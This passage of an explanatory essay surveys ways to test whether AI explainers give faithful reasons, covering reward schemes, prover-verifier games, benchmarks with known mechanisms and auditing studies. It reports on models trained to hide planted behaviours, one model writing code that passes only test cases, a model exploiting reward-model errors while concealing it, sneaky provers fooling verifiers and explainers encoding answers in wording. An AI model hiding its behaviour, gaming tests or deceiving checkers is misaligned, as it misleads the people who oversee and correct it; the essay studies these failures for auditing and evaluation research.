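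Millicent Li and colleagues' verbalisers seem to have taken this kind of shortcut, guessing people's details from their names. Those verbalisers were trained on known answers rather than approval, so the result doesn't show that approval causes such guessing.

Another objection is that graders could get help, such as a chess engine that checks whether a claimed threat exists. This would stop the explainer from earning approval for a false statement about the board, but it wouldn't show that the threat affected the choice of the engine being explained. Christiano and colleagues also argue that if graders become better informed, the explainer can imitate a better-informed grader. The two explainers would then differ in fewer cases, but might still differ where the agent has information that even the improved graders lack.

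Graders could also compare answers to related questions. In the rook position, moving White's king from g1 to f1 changes the engine's choice. An explainer that gives the same reason for both choices would look suspicious, even if each explanation sounded convincing on its own. Christiano and colleagues think comparing answers makes the human simulator's task harder, but that the simulator might still learn to keep its answers consistent. They are more hopeful about penalising long computations, because a direct translator can reuse work the agent has already done.

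The argument also applies only to questions with clear answers, such as "Did the engine examine the rook check on e1?" A vague question like "Does White want more space?" may not have one, so it isn't clear what a direct translator would be translating.

### Rewarding accurate predictions

One proposed remedy is to reward an explainer when its text helps someone predict the agent, whether or not anyone likes the text. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an explainer this way in *Translate Policy to Language*. The explainer receives the situation but not the agent's decision, so it can't simply restate the decision and justify it. It writes an analysis, and its reward depends on whether a reader could infer the decision from that analysis.

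Part of the reward comes sentence by sentence:

reward for a sentence = probability of the actual decision after the sentence − probability before it

Suppose a reader gives the agent's actual move a probability of 25 percent before reading the explanation. Three sentences change this to 40, then 35, then 80 percent. The explainer receives rewards of 0.15, −0.05 and 0.45 for these sentences, so misleading the reader lowers the total. It receives another 1 at the end if the reader's top choice is correct.

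Asking people for these probabilities would be slow, so three language models stood in for them. Their judgments are noisy, and Yang and colleagues therefore trained a separate reward model, called a rectified flow, on explanations from which the stand-ins had inferred the right decision. It starts with a random number for each possible decision and learns how to move those numbers towards the stand-ins' answers:

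loss = average of ‖(stand-in's answer − random start) − predicted change‖²

To score a new explanation, the reward model starts from several random points, applies the changes it has learned to each, and averages the results. This can remove much of the noise if the stand-ins' errors are random and about as large as the random variation in the starting points, but it would not remove a bias that all three stand-ins share.

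The main test measured how often GPT-4o could infer the decision from the explanation. The table also includes a version trained only on example explanations and another whose rewards came directly from the stand-ins.

| Task | Examples only | Rewards from stand-ins | Reward model | Reward model, stated decisions masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II combat | 0.582 | 0.640 | 0.764 | 0.743 |
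| Professional exam questions | 0.689 | 0.703 | 0.772 | 0.754 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.667 | 0.694 | 0.804 | 0.768 |

The explanations also helped people. In a test with 45 participants, who each saw three samples, people inferred the answer to mathematics problems 89 percent of the time, compared with 59 and 64 percent with explanations from two other training methods.

However, the mathematics and exam results are weak evidence about whether an AI can explain another agent's decisions. The published examples treat the correct answer as the decision, so an explainer can get the full reward by solving the problem itself. In one medical question, the explainer argued for a wrong answer before training and the right one afterward. That change makes it a better adviser, but it doesn't show that the explainer describes how another system decided.

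StarCraft is a better test because the decisions to be explained are an agent's actions, which need not be the best ones. But the explainer gets only a record of states, actions and rewards, not the agent's calculations. It has to predict the action and then give reasons for its own prediction, so it has the same substitution problem as QUEEN.

A reader could predict the engine's move perfectly without learning the right reason for it. In the rook position, an explanation that gave the true reason for pushing the pawn to h3 would earn the same reward as one that gave the irrelevant reason about guarding g4, unless the reader also had to predict the engine's move with the king on f1.

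An explainer could also earn the reward by hiding the decision in its wording. For example, a chess explainer might begin with "White" when the engine moved a pawn and with "The position" when it moved a piece. A trained reader could use this code, and masking the name of the move wouldn't remove it. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses this risk in proposals to reward a reporter for being useful to a second AI system. The mathematics results are unlikely to come from such a code, because nobody had taught one to the 45 people in the test.

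### Training for text that people can check

Another remedy aims to help listeners notice errors. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained two models against each other on grade-school mathematics. A small model, the verifier, learned to judge whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, was told either to be helpful and write a correct solution or to be sneaky and write a wrong one, and in both cases to get the verifier to accept it. Training alternated between the two models, so the verifier kept learning from new attempts to fool it.

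In the helpful role, a correct solution always earned a higher reward than a wrong one, however convincing the wrong one was. Among correct solutions, more convincing ones earned more. Training on approval alone, by contrast, can reward a persuasive mistake more than a correct solution that persuades nobody.

The researchers had earlier found that training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder for people to check in limited time. With the game, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately as training went on, even though only the small verifier had taken part in training. The prover solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call the "legibility tax". People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so the same training produced a model better at fooling them.

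The game needs problems with known answers, and, as Kirchner and colleagues point out, it rewards something different from faithfulness. A legible solution lets a reader check whether the answer is correct, regardless of how the model found it. A faithful explanation should describe the model's reasoning even when that reasoning is wrong. Rewarding sound arguments would therefore discourage an explainer from reporting an engine's mistakes, and QUEEN's training probably had this effect.

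*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the prover's work between two models. A solver learns only to find correct answers, and a translator turns its solutions into text that a weaker verifier can check. In experiments, this avoided the legibility tax. The paper also proves that the game's equilibria, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone, correspond exactly to translators that are both faithful and checkable.

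This arrangement resembles having an observed agent and a separate explainer, but the translator starts from the solver's finished solution. The translator can be faithful to that solution without revealing the computation behind it. An engine like Leela outputs a move and some lines of play, not a written solution that includes reasons. To reward a translator for giving the actual reasons for Leela's move, a trainer would need examples in which someone already knew what caused the move.

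## Testing for confabulation with agents whose reasons are known

Nobody can look up why Leela moved a pawn, so a tester can usually check an explanation only indirectly, by asking whether it is true of the board or helps a listener predict the next move. A confabulation can pass both checks. Gazzaniga and LeDoux recognised their patient's story about the chicken shed as a confabulation because they had chosen the pictures themselves. AI researchers can similarly build an agent whose reasons they know and test whether an explainer finds them.

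### Functions with a documented rule

The simplest agents of this kind are small programs. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 of them, each with a documented rule. One returns a country's capital, or "undefined" if the country is in South America. The explainer, a language model that can't see the code, chooses inputs, runs the program on them and describes the rule.

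The best explainer, GPT-4, failed to describe 48 percent of the programs adequately. In one published run, the program's output drops from 9.7 to 0.7 as the input passes 6. GPT-4 wrote that the output was 0.7 for every input above zero, even though it had measured 8.05 at an input of 5. A weaker model, Llama-2, often made up outputs without running the program. Current models would probably do much better, but the mistakes are useful examples because anyone can compare them with the code.

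The scores also depended heavily on how strict the test was. For programs that edit text, GPT-4 wrote code that reproduced the program's behaviour 23 percent of the time. When another model used GPT-4's plain-language description to choose among three examples, it chose correctly 82 percent of the time. A description can therefore be good enough for a reader to recognise a rule but not to carry it out.

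GPT-4 also tended to try common words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal little about a program that responds only to words about spiders. Giving it a list of examples, some relevant, raised its success on such programs from 56 to 89 percent. An explainer of KataGo has the same problem if none of the games it sees include a ring of stones.

FIND tests only whether a description gives the same outputs as the program, so a description that does so passes even if it is wrong about how the program computes them.

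### Networks compiled from programs

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) also produces networks whose computation is known, by compiling a short program into the weights of a transformer. One such program computes, at each point in a text, what fraction of the letters so far were "x". In the compiled network, one layer marks every x and a later layer averages the marks. A faithful explanation of the network has to match those steps.

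Lindner and colleagues also produced two networks that behave almost identically but work differently inside. They compressed a network that sorts numbers by training it to do the same job with fewer internal dimensions. The compressed version sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 means pointing in the same direction. The original represents where each number should go by switching on one of several slots, while the compressed version seems to represent it as a single quantity.

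Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to work backwards from a network's weights to the program compiled into it. The model recovered the exact program in more than 30 percent of tests and a program with the same behaviour in more than 70 percent. So roughly 40 percent of its answers behaved correctly but differed from the original program. Some of these differences may be trivial, but a test of behaviour alone would have missed all of them.

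Compiled networks look very unlike ordinary ones because most of their weights are zero. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 86 more realistic networks to follow known plans. During training, they copied activations from one input into the network's run on another, and rewarded the network if its output changed as it should under the plan. An earlier form of this training tested only the parts of the network assigned to the plan, so other parts could also help produce the output, even in a network that always gave the right answer. Gupta and colleagues prevented this by also penalising any change in output when they altered those other parts.

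InterpBench is meant for testing methods that trace a network's computation, and Gupta and colleagues say it isn't suitable for evaluating plain-language descriptions. FIND tests descriptions without taking the computation into account. An explainer for non-experts needs to pass both kinds of test.

### Models with a secret word

Fine-tuning can give a language model a secret that an explainer has to find. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) used models that each hint at one of 20 words but never say it. An activation oracle reads a model's activations and tries to name the word. Without the activations, the oracle's input would be the same for all 20 words, so it could be right at most 5 percent of the time.

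The researchers tested whether an oracle's confidence indicates whether its answer is right. They compared five confidence measures on four oracles, with 6,000 samples for each combination. The last column of the table gives the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 means confidence does not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The ranges cover the four oracles.

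| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | Correct answer has higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 |
| Probability of the answer word | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probabilities of the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |

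A non-expert would most naturally rely on the confidence number an oracle writes, but that number is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time. In another case, an oracle gave 100 percent confidence to both a right and a wrong answer about the hidden word "blue", but agreement among repeated answers was 75 percent for the right answer and 10 percent for the wrong one.

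For the last row, the researchers compared the probabilities the oracle gave to each of the 20 words instead of having it write freely. In almost all its wrong free-text answers, the oracle had written something like "secret" or "password" rather than any of these words. The comparison picked out the right word in a third to a half of those cases, so the oracle had information that its text left out. An explainer of chess moves might also do better at choosing from a list of possible reasons than at writing its own, provided the list includes the true reason.

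### Models with a planted fault

An auditor looking for a fault has no such list. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and trained them not to confess. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model, then submits ten guesses about its hidden behaviour and succeeds if at least one is correct.

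Using only ordinary conversation, the auditor succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool, which had a second model write many passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58 percent without reading any activations. Tools that use activations improved results on some models and worsened them on others. With one that pushed the target's activations towards honesty, success fell to 22.3 percent. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time following up. An auditor who didn't know which fault the researchers had planted could easily have mistaken such a false report for a discovery.

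Good evidence didn't always lead to a good explanation either. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A tool showed the auditor features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating.

An auditing game run by Anthropic is closer to explaining a strategy than AuditBench is, because the auditor must find the reason behind many behaviours at once, rather than just what a model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on text about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed errors in reward models (the programs that score a language model's answers during training), such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the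 errors and hide that it was doing so. To win, the auditor had to report that the model knew it was exploiting such errors.

According to Anthropic, auditors with natural language autoencoders won 12 to 15 percent of the time without seeing the model's training data, while auditors without them won less than 3 percent of the time. The autoencoders helped mainly by linking a behaviour, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, to the reason for it. Auditors who used them didn't find significantly more odd behaviours.

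This is some of the best evidence that a verbaliser can find a real reason, but the auditors still failed at least 85 percent of the time. The result also depended on which layer the autoencoder read. At a later layer, its descriptions mentioned particular biases but not reward models. And because the verbaliser began as a copy of the faulty model, it may have inherited information about the Oxford study. To check whether its descriptions were guesses based on that information, a tester could apply it to a model that has the same habits but was never trained on information about the study.

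### A test in five steps

Checking the Oxford result in this way would be an example of an agent swap, one of five steps that together make a demanding test of an explainer:

1. Fix the claims before testing.
2. Swap in an agent with the same behaviour and a different mechanism.
3. Intervene on the stated cause.
4. Ask about situations outside the observed ones.
5. Require calibrated confidence.

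To illustrate the whole test with the maze agents, suppose a tester builds 20 pairs, each with one key-seeker and one wall-follower. All the agents train on mazes with keys on either side, so moving a key later won't disrupt them. The explainers see only mazes where the shortest path runs along the left-hand wall and both agents take the same route.

One explainer sees only the routes, and the other also reads the agents' activations. The table gives their invented results.

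| Measure | Explainer that sees routes | Explainer that also reads activations |
|---|---|---|
| Turns a listener predicts correctly on familiar maps | 95% | 95% |
| Agents explained correctly | 20 of 40 | 33 of 40 |
| Pairs with both agents explained correctly | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Average stated confidence | 90% | 82.5% |

The first explainer writes "It takes the shortest way to the key" about every agent. On familiar maps, this sentence predicts every agent's behavior very well, although it is false for half of the agents.

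#### Fix the claims

The tester first turns each explanation into predictions that could prove false. For example, "It takes the shortest way to the key" becomes "If the key moves to the right-hand branch, the agent will turn right." *Would this change your answer?* tests claims that a particular edit to a prompt will change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the unclear cases in between.

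Fixing the claims in advance exposes explanations too vague to predict anything, and stops people from reinterpreting "it wanted the key" once they know the result. It also makes the tester count the misses. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked every claim made by four of Anthropic's released autoencoders against the text the observed model had read. The text contradicted or didn't support 76 to 93 percent of the claims. But a separate model that read only the autoencoders' descriptions could still pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96 percent of the time. A tester who looked only at how useful the descriptions were would badly overrate their accuracy.

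In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description called him Kristopher Ellis. When Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders themselves, false and unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. A different training method slowed the increase. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had earlier found that the rate stayed roughly constant.

A precise claim, such as the first explainer's sentence about the key, can also be wrong in a way that the available maps don't reveal.

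#### Swap the agent

The tester then gives the explainer the other agent in each pair and scores the two explanations together:

swap score = pairs with both agents explained correctly / pairs tested

The first explainer gets 0 of the 20 pairs right. It receives the same routes for both agents, so it writes the same explanation for both and must be wrong about one. The only accurate answer it could give from the routes is that the agent might be heading for the key or following the wall. Tossing a coin for each agent would get about five pairs right. The second explainer gets 14 pairs right, a score of 0.70, because it can use the activations to tell the agents apart.

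This step catches explanations based on the agent's behaviour or on general expectations. Millicent Li and colleagues' verbalisers failed a similar swap because they named details of invented people about as accurately for a model that had never learned those details.

The swap misses errors that apply equally to both agents. An explainer might also pass by using a clue unrelated to the agent's decision. If the wall-followers had smaller networks, the explainer could learn to output "follows the wall" whenever it was given a small network.

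A similar test in chess could compare Stockfish 8, whose scoring terms are handwritten, with a copy that lacks the king-safety term. The explainer would see only positions where both versions choose the same move. If it said the king-safety score had decided the move in both versions, it would be wrong about the copy. It could still correctly say that the copy avoided a checkmate, because the copy's search can find checkmates without the term.

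#### Intervene on the stated cause

If the explainer says that the agent turned left because the key was there, the tester moves the key to the right. The tester also moves something irrelevant, such as a lamp, because an agent might react to any change in the maze. Suppose each agent faces 50 junctions under each condition:

effect of the key = share of turns that change when the key moves − share that change when the lamp moves

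A key-seeker changes 46 of 50 turns when the key moves and 2 of 50 when the lamp moves, so the effect is 0.92 − 0.04 = 0.88. A wall-follower changes 3 turns when the key moves and 2 when the lamp moves, so the effect is 0.02. The sentence that predicted 95 percent of the wall-follower's turns on familiar maps now predicts 6 percent.

The irrelevant change matters even more when the tester edits activations. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, told language models that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer, then looked for signs that the models used this cue when they explained their answers. In the most promising case, a pattern in the activations identified the cue very accurately, and editing it had a clearly larger effect than a comparable random edit. But when he repeated the whole procedure with scrambled cue labels, the resulting pattern produced 61 to 76 percent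 of that effect. Most of the effect therefore had little to do with which answer the cue named, and comparison with the random edit alone would not have revealed this.

Intervening on the stated cause catches reasons that are true of the situation but did not affect the choice. It can wrongly reject a real cause if the agent has a backup, as with ChessGPT's information about check. It also misses any cause the explanation leaves out. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, the cue made three models choose the wrong answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often, yet three of the four models he tested credited the cue in at most 1.8 percent of their explanations. A tester who intervened only on the reasons the models gave would almost never have removed the cue.

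#### Leave the familiar maps

An explanation can name the right cause and still claim too much. Suppose the key-seekers can plan only 12 squares ahead and follow the left-hand wall when the key is farther away. All the familiar mazes are small, so this limit has never affected their moves. A listener who has read "It takes the shortest way to the key" correctly predicts only 18 of 50 turns in larger mazes. Adding "if the key is within 12 squares, and otherwise it follows the left-hand wall" raises this to 46.

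This step catches the kind of exception that GPT-4 overlooked in FIND. Stating the exception adds only a few words to the explanation, so a beginner can still use it. But the tester has to know or guess where to look, which is much easier when the tester has set the agent's limits. Testing on new mazes also can't distinguish two agents that search differently but always choose the same path.

#### Ask how sure the explainer is

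Finally, the explainer attaches a confidence to each explanation. It is well calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the explanations it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. To measure this, the tester groups explanations by confidence and calculates

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of explanations in the group × |share correct − average confidence|)

The explainer that sees only routes reports 90 percent confidence every time and is right half the time, so its calibration error is |0.50 − 0.90| = 0.40. The other explainer gives 30 explanations with 90 percent confidence, of which 27 are correct, and 10 with 60 percent confidence, of which 6 are correct. Its accuracy matches its confidence at both levels, so its calibration error is zero.

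Beginners can use a number like this to decide how much to rely on an explanation they can't check. The oracle results suggest taking the number from agreement among repeated answers or from the explainer's probabilities, because the confidence the explainer states in writing may mean nothing.

Measuring calibration can identify an explainer that states guesses as facts, but not whether it can tell good explanations from bad ones. In this set-up, an explainer that always wrote "shortest way to the key" with 50 percent confidence would have a calibration error of zero. Torrielli and colleagues therefore also report how often correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. An explainer calibrated on these 40 agents could still be confidently wrong about an agent that navigates by some other method.

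### Are planted reasons too easy to find?

An explainer that passes all five steps might still fail on Leela, because a planted reason is usually simpler than one a network learned for itself. *Would this change your answer?* gives the strongest evidence for this objection. Activation oracles, autoencoders and feature labels had all helped auditors find planted behaviours, but none improved predictions about natural ones. The result held when models from three companies made the predictions.

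Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their planted behaviours may be easier to find because fine-tuning changes only a small, readable part of what a network represents. Average success also varied, from 51.3 percent on models that had read documents describing their behaviour and received the milder training against confessing to 22.2 percent on models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. A high score may therefore partly reflect how the researchers planted the behaviour.

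These tests are more informative when an explainer fails than when it passes. Lindner and colleagues call evaluations on compiled networks "a minimum bar rather than a full validation", so an explainer that passes has only earned a harder test. But if it invents a reason for an agent that has one simple, documented reason, we have little cause to believe what it says about Leela.

An explainer that fails these tests might still work on ordinary agents. If it was designed for ordinary networks, it might do badly on a compiled network just because that network's weights are so unusual, so networks like those in InterpBench are a fairer test. Some planted reasons are also harder to find than natural ones. Unlike chess engines, for example, the AuditBench models had learned to deny their behaviour.

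Testers can also use natural behaviour, as *Would this change your answer?* does. Investigating one behaviour costs about one or two dollars, and running the model on edited prompts shows whether each claim was right. In chess, a tester could edit a position and run the engine again. This tests the explainer on the agent people care about, but it shows only which features of the input changed the agent's choice. Testers can more easily check whether an explanation also describes the computation correctly if they use an agent built so that its reasons are known.
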